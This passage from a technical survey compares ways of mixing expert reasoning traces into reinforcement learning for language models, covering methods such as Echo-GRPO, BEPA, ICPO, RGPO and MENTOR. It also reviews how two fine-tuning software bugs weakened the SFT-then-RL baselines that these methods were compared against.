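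However, its developers had reported 51.8% with the same base model and benchmarks, a figure that Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) quote in *Think Outside the Policy*. The 7.5-point gap is twice MOER's lead over GRPO. TRAPO, which uses adaptive prefixes, collapsed to 2.0% in the rerun. Zhong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the amount of expert text, which can appear in four of TRAPO's eight attempts. Su and colleagues had reported no such collapse, so these methods may be very sensitive to their settings.

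The model also has to be able to finish the solution from the prefix it is given. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* tested QuestA, which shows the model the first half of an expert solution as a hint. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, QuestA raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 1.3 points but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B by 1.6.

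### Restating the expert's solution

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Reason in the Words You Speak*, have the model paraphrase the whole expert trace before training starts. They call the method Echo-GRPO and use it mainly to train models that answer questions about videos. To choose each token of the paraphrase, the program

1. computes the model's next-token probabilities with the expert's trace in the prompt, along with an instruction to restate it, and keeps the five most probable tokens,
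2. computes the probabilities of those tokens when the prompt contains only the question,
3. multiplies the two sets of probabilities, rescales them and picks a token from the result.

Suppose the expert wrote "a school of fish". When the model can see the expert's trace, it might give "school" a probability of 0.6 and "several" 0.3. Without the trace, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.2. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.012 for "school" and 0.06 for "several", so "several" is five times as likely. The trainer then uses the finished paraphrase in place of one of six rollouts.

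Paraphrasing helps with the third premise, because it brings the policy that generated the data closer to the current one. It doesn't restore the other two. The expert's trace influenced every token, so neither the states nor the advantages are those of the unaided model.

The paper also contains the most direct evidence on what the clip does to expert tokens. Lee and colleagues put the old policy in the denominator of the ratio, the choice that makes the clip very strict for unlikely tokens. They then switched the clip off for different sets of tokens. The scores are averages over three video benchmarks, for a model with 4 billion parameters:

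| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| GRPO without expert traces | 56.0 |
| Original expert traces, normal clip | 35.9 |
| Clip off for all tokens | 40.8 |
| Clip off for a random subset | 48.4 |
| Clip off for the same number of important tokens | 52.0 |
| Echo-GRPO | 58.2 |

The important tokens are mainly words such as nouns from the question and the answer options. Exempting them from clipping worked better than exempting random tokens, which supports the claim that clipping suppresses content the model needs. But removing clipping entirely did worse than either, so clipping was also preventing harmful updates. Even with the best exemption, the model performed worse than one trained with plain GRPO.

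In a larger run with about 9,000 training examples, paraphrasing reduced the share of samples containing a clipped token from 26.1% with the original traces to 7.9%, close to the 7.8% with GRPO. It had less effect on which kinds of token were clipped, as important words made up 71.8% of clipped tokens with the original traces and 67.5% with the paraphrases.

Across five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.2% with Echo-GRPO and 55.9% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.2% with both. The lead was larger on three mathematics competitions, at 41.1% against 33.3%, but the model answered each of the 90 problems only once, so the difference is seven problems.

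A simpler method, in which the model paraphrases the trace on request, scored 56.9% on the three video benchmarks, compared with 52.7% when a different model of similar size did the paraphrasing. This suggests that the model's own wording matters, although the other model may also have been worse at paraphrasing.

### Carrying out the expert's plan

For agents that operate a computer, the expert and the model may not even share a set of actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, trained UI-TARS 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns screenshots directly into mouse and keyboard actions. Their expert, Agent S2, divides the work between a planner and other components and uses some commands that UI-TARS lacks. Their method, BEPA, has the model redo the expert's work:

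1. GPT-4o summarises each successful expert run as a short plan.
2. The model attempts the task with the plan in its prompt. The trainer stores the successful attempts, one per task.
3. During GRPO, the model makes eight attempts at each task without a plan. If all eight fail, the stored run replaces one of them.
4. If any attempt succeeds, the trainer stores that one instead.

In the second step, the model reaches every state by its own actions, but it has a plan that it won't have later. The fourth step comes closer to restoring the first premise, because the stored run is then an unaided rollout by a recent copy of the model. Trust-region methods handle this kind of stale data much better than expert data.

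Wang and colleagues measured the change on 19 tasks, using the untrained model's token probabilities. The last column shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, between the distribution of token probabilities in each set and in the model's own rollouts.

| Source of the run | Tokens with probability below 0.2 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, original format | 58.3% | 0.204 |
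| Expert, converted to the model's format | 32.5% | 0.168 |
| Model following the expert's plan | 10.5% | 0.153 |
| Stored runs after replacement | 19.9% | 0.037 |
| Model's own rollouts | 27.0% | 0 |

Runs that follow a plan overshoot the target because they contain fewer unlikely tokens than the model's ordinary runs. Training on them without replacement markedly reduced entropy.

The test was OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks. These are the success rates in percent:

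| Training | 128 training tasks | 241 held-out tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 5.7 | 22.9 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 5.3 | 23.6 |
| LUFFY | 65.4 | 2.2 | 24.1 |
| Planned runs, no replacement | 69.2 | 5.1 | 27.3 |
| Replacement, no planned runs | 71.7 | 7.5 | 29.7 |
| BEPA | 73.2 | 10.3 | 32.1 |

The held-out column is a better measure of what the model learned in general, because the last column, which Wang and colleagues emphasise, includes the training tasks. BEPA solved about 25 held-out tasks, compared with 14 before training, while LUFFY solved only about 5.

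### Help in the prompt that later disappears

BEPA removes the plan from the prompt before training on a stored run. Two other methods depend even more on removing this kind of help from the prompt. Doing so creates a mismatch, because the model chose each token with the help in its prompt, but the update raises the token's probability given the prompt without it. If removing the help lowers every token's probability by 1%, a 1,000-token response becomes about 23,000 times less likely.

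The advantages can also be wrong for the unaided model. Suppose a model given the hint that substitution solves an equation succeeds 80% of the time after choosing substitution. Without the hint, it succeeds 10% of the time with substitution and 30% of the time with factoring. Training on the guided successes makes substitution more likely, which lowers the unaided success rate until the model also learns the later steps.

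Huang, Tang and colleagues' method, ICPO, uses a weak form of help, a worked example of a different problem:

1. Sample eight ordinary rollouts for a problem.
2. Put a solved problem from the MATH training set in front of the question and sample one more response.
3. If that response is correct, substitute it for one of the eight. Otherwise discard it.
4. Train on the group, with the example removed from the prompt.

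Since the same model writes every response, the trainer can record the exact denominator of the probability ratio, which LUFFY lacked. If a token has a probability of 0.30 with the example and 0.06 without it, its ratio starts at 0.2. ICPO then passes the ratio x through x / (x + 0.01), a steeper version of LUFFY's shaping function, which undoes much of the exact correction. A token equally likely with and without the example gets a gradient coefficient of only about 0.01, while one with a ratio of 0.01 gets 0.25. The shaped ratio stays below 1, so the clip's upper limit never applies to these responses.

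With ICPO, Huang and colleagues raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six mathematics benchmarks to 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 65.7%, compared with 63.5%. Part of the gain may come from extra sampling, because GRPO with 16 rollouts reached 50.7% and 64.3%. But adding rollouts to GRPO barely changed the model's perplexity on MATH-500, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, while ICPO lowered it. This suggests that the examples changed the policy in a way that extra sampling didn't.

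Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, give stronger help, from the solution to the same problem. RGPO works like this:

1. Train for one pass through the data with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. After each pass, reveal one more segment of the reference solution for every problem the model never solved unaided, and hide one for every problem it did solve.
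3. On later passes, sample unaided responses first. If the problem has a hint, sample further responses with the hint, an earlier attempt and its score in the prompt.
4. Keep a guided response only if it earns a higher reward than every unaided one.
5. Update on the unaided responses with GRPO, and add a small SFT loss on the kept responses, with the original prompt as input.

The GRPO part uses only unaided rollouts, so its states and advantages match those in the theorem as closely as they do in ordinary training. The guided text is used only for imitation, with a coefficient of 0.01 or less and no trust region.

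Hints make successes much easier to find. If the model succeeds in 0.1% of unaided attempts and 20% of attempts with a hint, eight unaided attempts have a 0.8% chance of including at least one success. Giving the model a hint in four of the eight raises that chance to 59%.

Phan and colleagues tested removing hints in a simulation with artificial problems and partly wrong reference solutions. On hard problems that the policy hadn't seen, GRPO solved none and RGPO solved 99.5%. Training directly on the references reached 12.8%, as did RGPO without its reward test. A policy that always trained with the full solution in the prompt fell to 1%, which is chance level, once the solution was removed, because it had learned to copy the answer.

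With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, RGPO averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for GRPO. However, the GRPO baseline looks weak. On MATH, GRPO reached 44.0% and RGPO reached 55.2%, while *Selective Expert Guidance* reports 65.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same base model. That run used different training problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but RGPO's lead might be smaller over a better-trained baseline.

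### Expert choices at uncertain tokens

*Selective Expert Guidance* introduces MENTOR, which brings in the expert while the model is writing:

1. Sample some ordinary rollouts.
2. Sample others from a mixture, (1 − w) × the model's probabilities + w × the expert's. The weight w is the model's entropy at that token divided by a threshold, up to a maximum of 1.
3. Calculate the advantages of ordinary rollouts only from one another.
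4. Give a guided rollout a positive advantage if its reward exceeds the ordinary average, and zero otherwise. Reduce this advantage gradually during training.
5. Update on both kinds with the clipped objective.

If the threshold is the 95th percentile of entropy, the expert alone chooses the most uncertain 5% of tokens and has a smaller influence on the rest. To save time, the model drafts several tokens and the expert checks them together. The method requires an expert that has the same vocabulary as the model and whose probabilities the trainer can compute, so published R1 traces aren't enough.

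MENTOR comes closer to satisfying the first premise than a method that uses full expert traces, because most of the text before each token is the model's own. The third step protects the second premise for ordinary rollouts, since guided successes don't lower their advantages the way expert traces do in LUFFY. The sampler's exact probabilities are available, but the published objective doesn't use them to correct for the expert's influence. It uses GRPO's usual ratio, with the old policy in the denominator.

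MENTOR raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 42.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 46.7% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The average rose from 31.0% to 35.3% on the 3-billion-parameter version and from 20.6% to 23.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. LUFFY gained at most 0.9 points over ordinary reinforcement learning on any of the three models. The model trained with MENTOR also learned to check its results, but it copied fewer of the expert's superficial habits than the model trained with LUFFY.

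### What the model may fail to take over

Guidance to which the model assigns high probability resembles what it would have written anyway, so all these designs risk losing what was new in the expert's solution. BEPA started with 115 successful expert runs, and the model could reproduce only 88 of them even with the plan in its prompt. The other 27 never entered BEPA's store of planned runs, and they probably included some of the skills the model most lacked. ICPO and RGPO have the same limitation because they discard guided responses that fail.

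In Echo-GRPO, the trade-off depends on how many candidate tokens the expert's trace can contribute. Raising the number from 5 to 10 gave the model's own preferences more influence, but the average score fell from 58.2% to 53.4%, below the score of GRPO without an expert. Lee and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that drifted from the expert's meaning.

MENTOR does little to correct confident mistakes. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01, its entropy is 0.056. With a threshold of 1, an expert that gives the right token a probability of 0.95 raises that token's probability to only about 0.06.

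MOER avoids some of this loss because the rollback restores the full expert trace whenever the model can't finish, but that trace again contains many unlikely tokens. MOER and LUFFY each solved about two-thirds of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 at least once in 256 attempts, more than GRPO did, so shortening the expert's part did not visibly reduce the number of problems solved there. With Qwen3-8B-Base, ICPO solved an average of 74.9% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 68.3% for GRPO, so even help that the model puts into its own words can extend what it can solve.

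## How guided training compares with fine-tuning first and RL second

Papers on mixed-policy methods present them as an improvement on an older two-stage recipe, which finishes fine-tuning on expert traces before reinforcement learning starts. Su and colleagues reported that TRAPO beat this recipe by 2.3 points. They argue that a separate fine-tuning stage locks the model into rigid imitation and makes it forget what it knew. *SRFT* also replaces "two-stage sequential methods" with a single stage, adding the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning losses together in every batch.

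In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues reported that many of these comparisons used faulty baselines. After they fixed two software bugs, SFT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on mathematics than every mixed-policy method in their comparison.

### Two bugs in the fine-tuning software

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many processors. A trainer usually splits a large batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then makes one update. To save GPU memory, it can keep the optimiser in the computer's main memory. With that setting, DeepSpeed passed only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimiser. If each GPU split its share of a batch into eight micro-batches, seven-eighths of the examples had no effect on the update.

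The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and affected several programs built on it, including OpenRLHF, which Yan and colleagues used for LUFFY's SFT baseline. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the bug lowered only the baselines' scores. DeepSpeed's developers have since accepted a fix.

The second bug was in how OpenRLHF averaged the loss. SFT should average over all the response tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF averaged within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. If one micro-batch has 1,000 response tokens and another has 4,000, each token in the first counts four times as much as a token in the second.

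Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge:

| SFT software | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The optimiser bug accounts for nearly all of the gap. Fixing only the loss added 0.8 points, about as much as scores varied between runs, though it also made the training loss much steadier. The repaired OpenRLHF closely matches verl, whose SFT code is independent, which is good evidence that no other large error remains.

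SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason. Its developers fine-tuned with one-tenth of LUFFY's learning rate and twice its batch size. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3% from SFT alone with those settings and 53.8% with LUFFY's, which cuts SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

### The corrected comparison

For the main test, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned for three passes on LUFFY's 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, then ran GRPO for 500 steps. They repeated both stages with three random seeds. They also reran LUFFY and ReLIFT, which alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT on problems the model fails. They used published scores for the other methods, including HPT, which applies SFT to a problem when all the model's attempts fail and GRPO otherwise.

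All scores are percentages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three benchmarks in other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
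| LUFFY, published | 50.1 | 57.8 | – |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT, published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT, published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

The two-stage model scores 3.8 points higher in mathematics than the best mixed-policy method on Qwen and 22.2 points higher on Llama. The reruns used one seed each, and LUFFY's rerun scored 3.8 points below its published result, so the published score is the fairer comparison. The two-stage model still beats that score by 6.9 points, and its own average varied by only about 0.3 points between seeds.

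The table leaves out RL-PLUS, whose reported 53.4% on the same six Qwen benchmarks is slightly above SRFT's score. On Llama, RL-PLUS averages 29.1% over six benchmarks, while the two-stage model would average 36.4% even if it scored zero on the sixth.

SRFT leads the two-stage recipe by 2.6 points in other subjects. Most of that comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 46.4% against 40.6%. The test has only 198 questions, so the difference is about 11 answers, and SRFT's score is a published figure that Limozin and colleagues didn't reproduce. The result is too uncertain to show that SRFT generalises better, but the two-stage recipe didn't score higher on every test.

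Three passes of SFT present about 138,000 expert traces to the model, while LUFFY's 500 steps present 64,000. Limozin and colleagues emphasise that their recipe uses less computation, but this is true only of the version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised the learning rate fivefold. They estimate that this version uses 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, against 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. By the same method, the 500-step version would use about 14.4 × 10¹⁹, more than twice as many as LUFFY. The short version is the stronger evidence against mixed training, because it beat every mixed-policy method in the table on mathematics with about half as much computation as LUFFY.

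### Would the correction change TRAPO's result?

Limozin and colleagues didn't test TRAPO, but their scores can be averaged over its five benchmarks. Their two-stage model averages 62.5%, compared with TRAPO's published 56.6%. Corrected SFT alone averages 57.1%, so it matches TRAPO without any reinforcement learning.

The two studies used the same base model and largely the same problems, but they differ in other ways:

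| | Limozin and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expert traces | 46,000 | 92,000, two per problem |
| SFT | 3 passes, batches of 64, in verl | 2 passes, batches of 32, in OpenRLHF |
| Learning rate for RL | 0.000001 | 0.000005 in the main text, 0.000001 in the appendix |
| Length of RL | 500 steps | Not stated for the main runs |
| Prompt | Detailed instructions for reasoning | Minimal template |
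| Grading | Math-Verify | Math-Verify and a second grader |

Differences in evaluation probably don't explain a gap of almost six points. Both studies sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Su and colleagues' scores for LUFFY also average 55.5% on these benchmarks, the same as its published average.

Su and colleagues' SFT model scored 50.3%, nearly seven points below the corrected SFT baseline, although it trained on more traces for more updates. OpenRLHF's loss-averaging bug probably affected it. The DeepSpeed bug may have too, but they don't say whether they kept the optimiser in main memory.

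The weak start carried over into reinforcement learning. The average reward in Su and colleagues' two-stage run was 0.65 after 80 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 0.73 after 400, while in Limozin and colleagues' run it was above 0.8 from the beginning.

The evidence for forgetting also looks much weaker after the correction. Su and colleagues' two-stage model averaged 44.5% on two general benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for TRAPO, but the corrected model averages 69.6%. A direct test would still require training TRAPO and the corrected recipe with the same software, prompts and data.

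### Other comparisons

The developers of the mixed-policy methods don't seem to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have repeated the corrected comparison directly. Zhong and colleagues' October 2026 paper on MOER appears to contradict the correction. Using the same base model, traces and six mathematics benchmarks, they report 44.1% for SFT, 48.2% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning and 49.1% for MOER. But they don't cite the correction, and their SFT and GRPO averages in other subjects are identical to those in the LUFFY paper. They probably copied the old baselines. If so, their table isn't independent evidence. The corrected two-stage model scores 7.9 points higher than MOER.

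An earlier study supports the two-stage recipe with different data. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B model and estimated the score at which each method would level off. The estimates were 78.1 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning, 76.9 for SFT alone, 74.3 for reinforcement learning alone and 72.7 for LUFFY, the best of three mixed methods. (Easy school problems make up 61% of their test set, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.)

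This comparison favours SFT, which had 889,000 traces, while the mixed methods had 37,000. But the amount of data can't explain the whole difference, because SFT on just 1,000 selected traces reached 73.8, which is above LUFFY's estimated limit. On Llama 3.2 3B, the same 1,000 traces gave 24.0, compared with 8.5 for LUFFY and 12.2 for HPT.

Ding and colleagues also started the mixed methods from a model that had already finished SFT, a case that Limozin and colleagues left open. Ordinary reinforcement learning outperformed them from that starting point, and SRFT didn't converge stably. The mixed methods learned efficiently from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematics model on which their developers had tested them. Their early success may therefore depend partly on a base model that already solves many of the problems.

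Some evidence points the other way. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares training in separate stages with a unified procedure that mixes 2% or 5% of midtraining data into mathematical training. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning on 20,000 questions from other fields. The unified models started with lower accuracy than the staged one but had overtaken it after 3,000 updates. This suggests that a benchmark score taken right after training can miss differences in how well a model learns later, though it isn't a test of LUFFY or TRAPO because midtraining data needn't be expert solutions.

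### Why a large move during fine-tuning can be safe

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model a great deal, and no trust region limits the change. For SFT, Limozin and colleagues made about 2,200 updates at a learning rate 50 times higher than the one they used for reinforcement learning. Afterwards the model wrote answers of about 5,000 tokens in R1's verbose style and scored 24.6% on GPQA, no better than guessing among four options.

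These results are consistent with the theory behind trust regions. SFT has no surrogate objective that must be kept reliable, and its training data are fixed, so a bad update can't make the next batch worse. In Su and colleagues' toy experiment, too, the model had recovered by the end of SFT.

When reinforcement learning begins, the fine-tuned model generates the rollouts, and the expert's text no longer supplies any states or advantages. The first two premises of the improvement theorem therefore hold about as well as in ordinary GRPO. Limozin and colleagues also clip the importance ratio at 0.8 and 1.28. The theorem compares each new policy only with the one before it, so it doesn't matter how far fine-tuning moved the model.

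The starting policy affects the amount of useful data. Reinforcement learning on Llama began with a training reward of about 60% after SFT, whereas LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. If a model solves each problem 60% of the time, 98% of groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 8% at a success rate of 1%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true shares would differ, but a model that often succeeds from the start gets far more signal from its own attempts.

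In these runs, reinforcement learning then reversed much of the damage from SFT. The GPQA score rose from 24.6% to 40.6%, and answers shortened to about 3,700 tokens.

SFT helps only up to a point. Ding and colleagues tracked the loss on held-out expert traces during SFT and started reinforcement learning from different points. With the largest dataset, the estimated final limit was 81.1 when SFT stopped early and 85.7 when it continued until the held-out loss had levelled off. With a smaller set of easy problems, continuing SFT until that loss had risen more than 10% above its minimum sharply reduced what reinforcement learning could add. Developers can therefore use held-out loss to decide when to stop SFT, although it doesn't measure the distance from the original model.

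### When fine-tuning doesn't produce useful rollouts

The two-stage recipe depends on SFT making the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work. This can fail when the aim is to teach new facts. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, address this case by using a mixed-policy method after SFT instead of in place of it. Their procedure has three stages:

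1. The model extracts simple questions and answers from each sentence of a document and learns them by SFT.
2. With the document in its prompt, the model writes broader questions and a "golden" answer to each.
3. The model answers these questions eight times without the document, and the trainer adds the golden answer to the group. It applies GRPO's clipped objective to the model's answers and the SFT loss, multiplied by the advantage, to the golden one.

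In the last stage, called Golden-GRPO, the golden answer's advantage shrinks as more of the model's own attempts succeed, as in LUFFY. The reward also gives partial credit for format and wording.

Hou and colleagues compared four versions of the third stage on Qwen3-4B, all after the same SFT. One test covers facts the model didn't know, and the other covers invented facts that contradict its beliefs. Scores are percentages:

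| Final stage | Unknown facts | Contradictory facts |
|---|---|---|
| More SFT | 14.1 | 19.4 |
| GRPO | 1.8 | 14.2 |
| LUFFY | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| Golden-GRPO | 35.1 | 43.7 |

In this setting, SFT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning failed. On unknown facts it scored lower than the untrained model, which got 4.3%. Hou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of successful rollouts, since learning isolated facts didn't prepare the model for questions that combine them. The learning rate may also have contributed. They report a rate of 0.00002 for the third stage, 20 times the rate in Limozin and colleagues' main runs, and GRPO might not have failed at a lower rate.

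Golden-GRPO doesn't limit how strongly unlikely tokens affect training, although Su and colleagues found that adding plain SFT loss to reinforcement learning made TRAPO's performance collapse. Two differences may explain why Golden-GRPO still worked. An unlikely token in a golden answer is often the new fact the model is meant to learn, so reducing its effect would hinder that learning. Hou and colleagues also used a reference penalty with a coefficient of 5, at least 50 times what they describe as typical. They didn't test the method without this penalty.

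They attribute LUFFY's lower score to its importance ratio, which is close to zero for tokens that state a fact the model hasn't learned. Their analysis leaves out LUFFY's shaping function, but even with it, the gradient on these tokens is much weaker than in SFT.

The gain was smaller with Llama 3.2 3B, where the full procedure scored 30.5% on contradictory facts, compared with 27.2% for the best SFT-based method. Hou and colleagues tested only one round of new facts, so it is unclear whether the model would keep them through later rounds.
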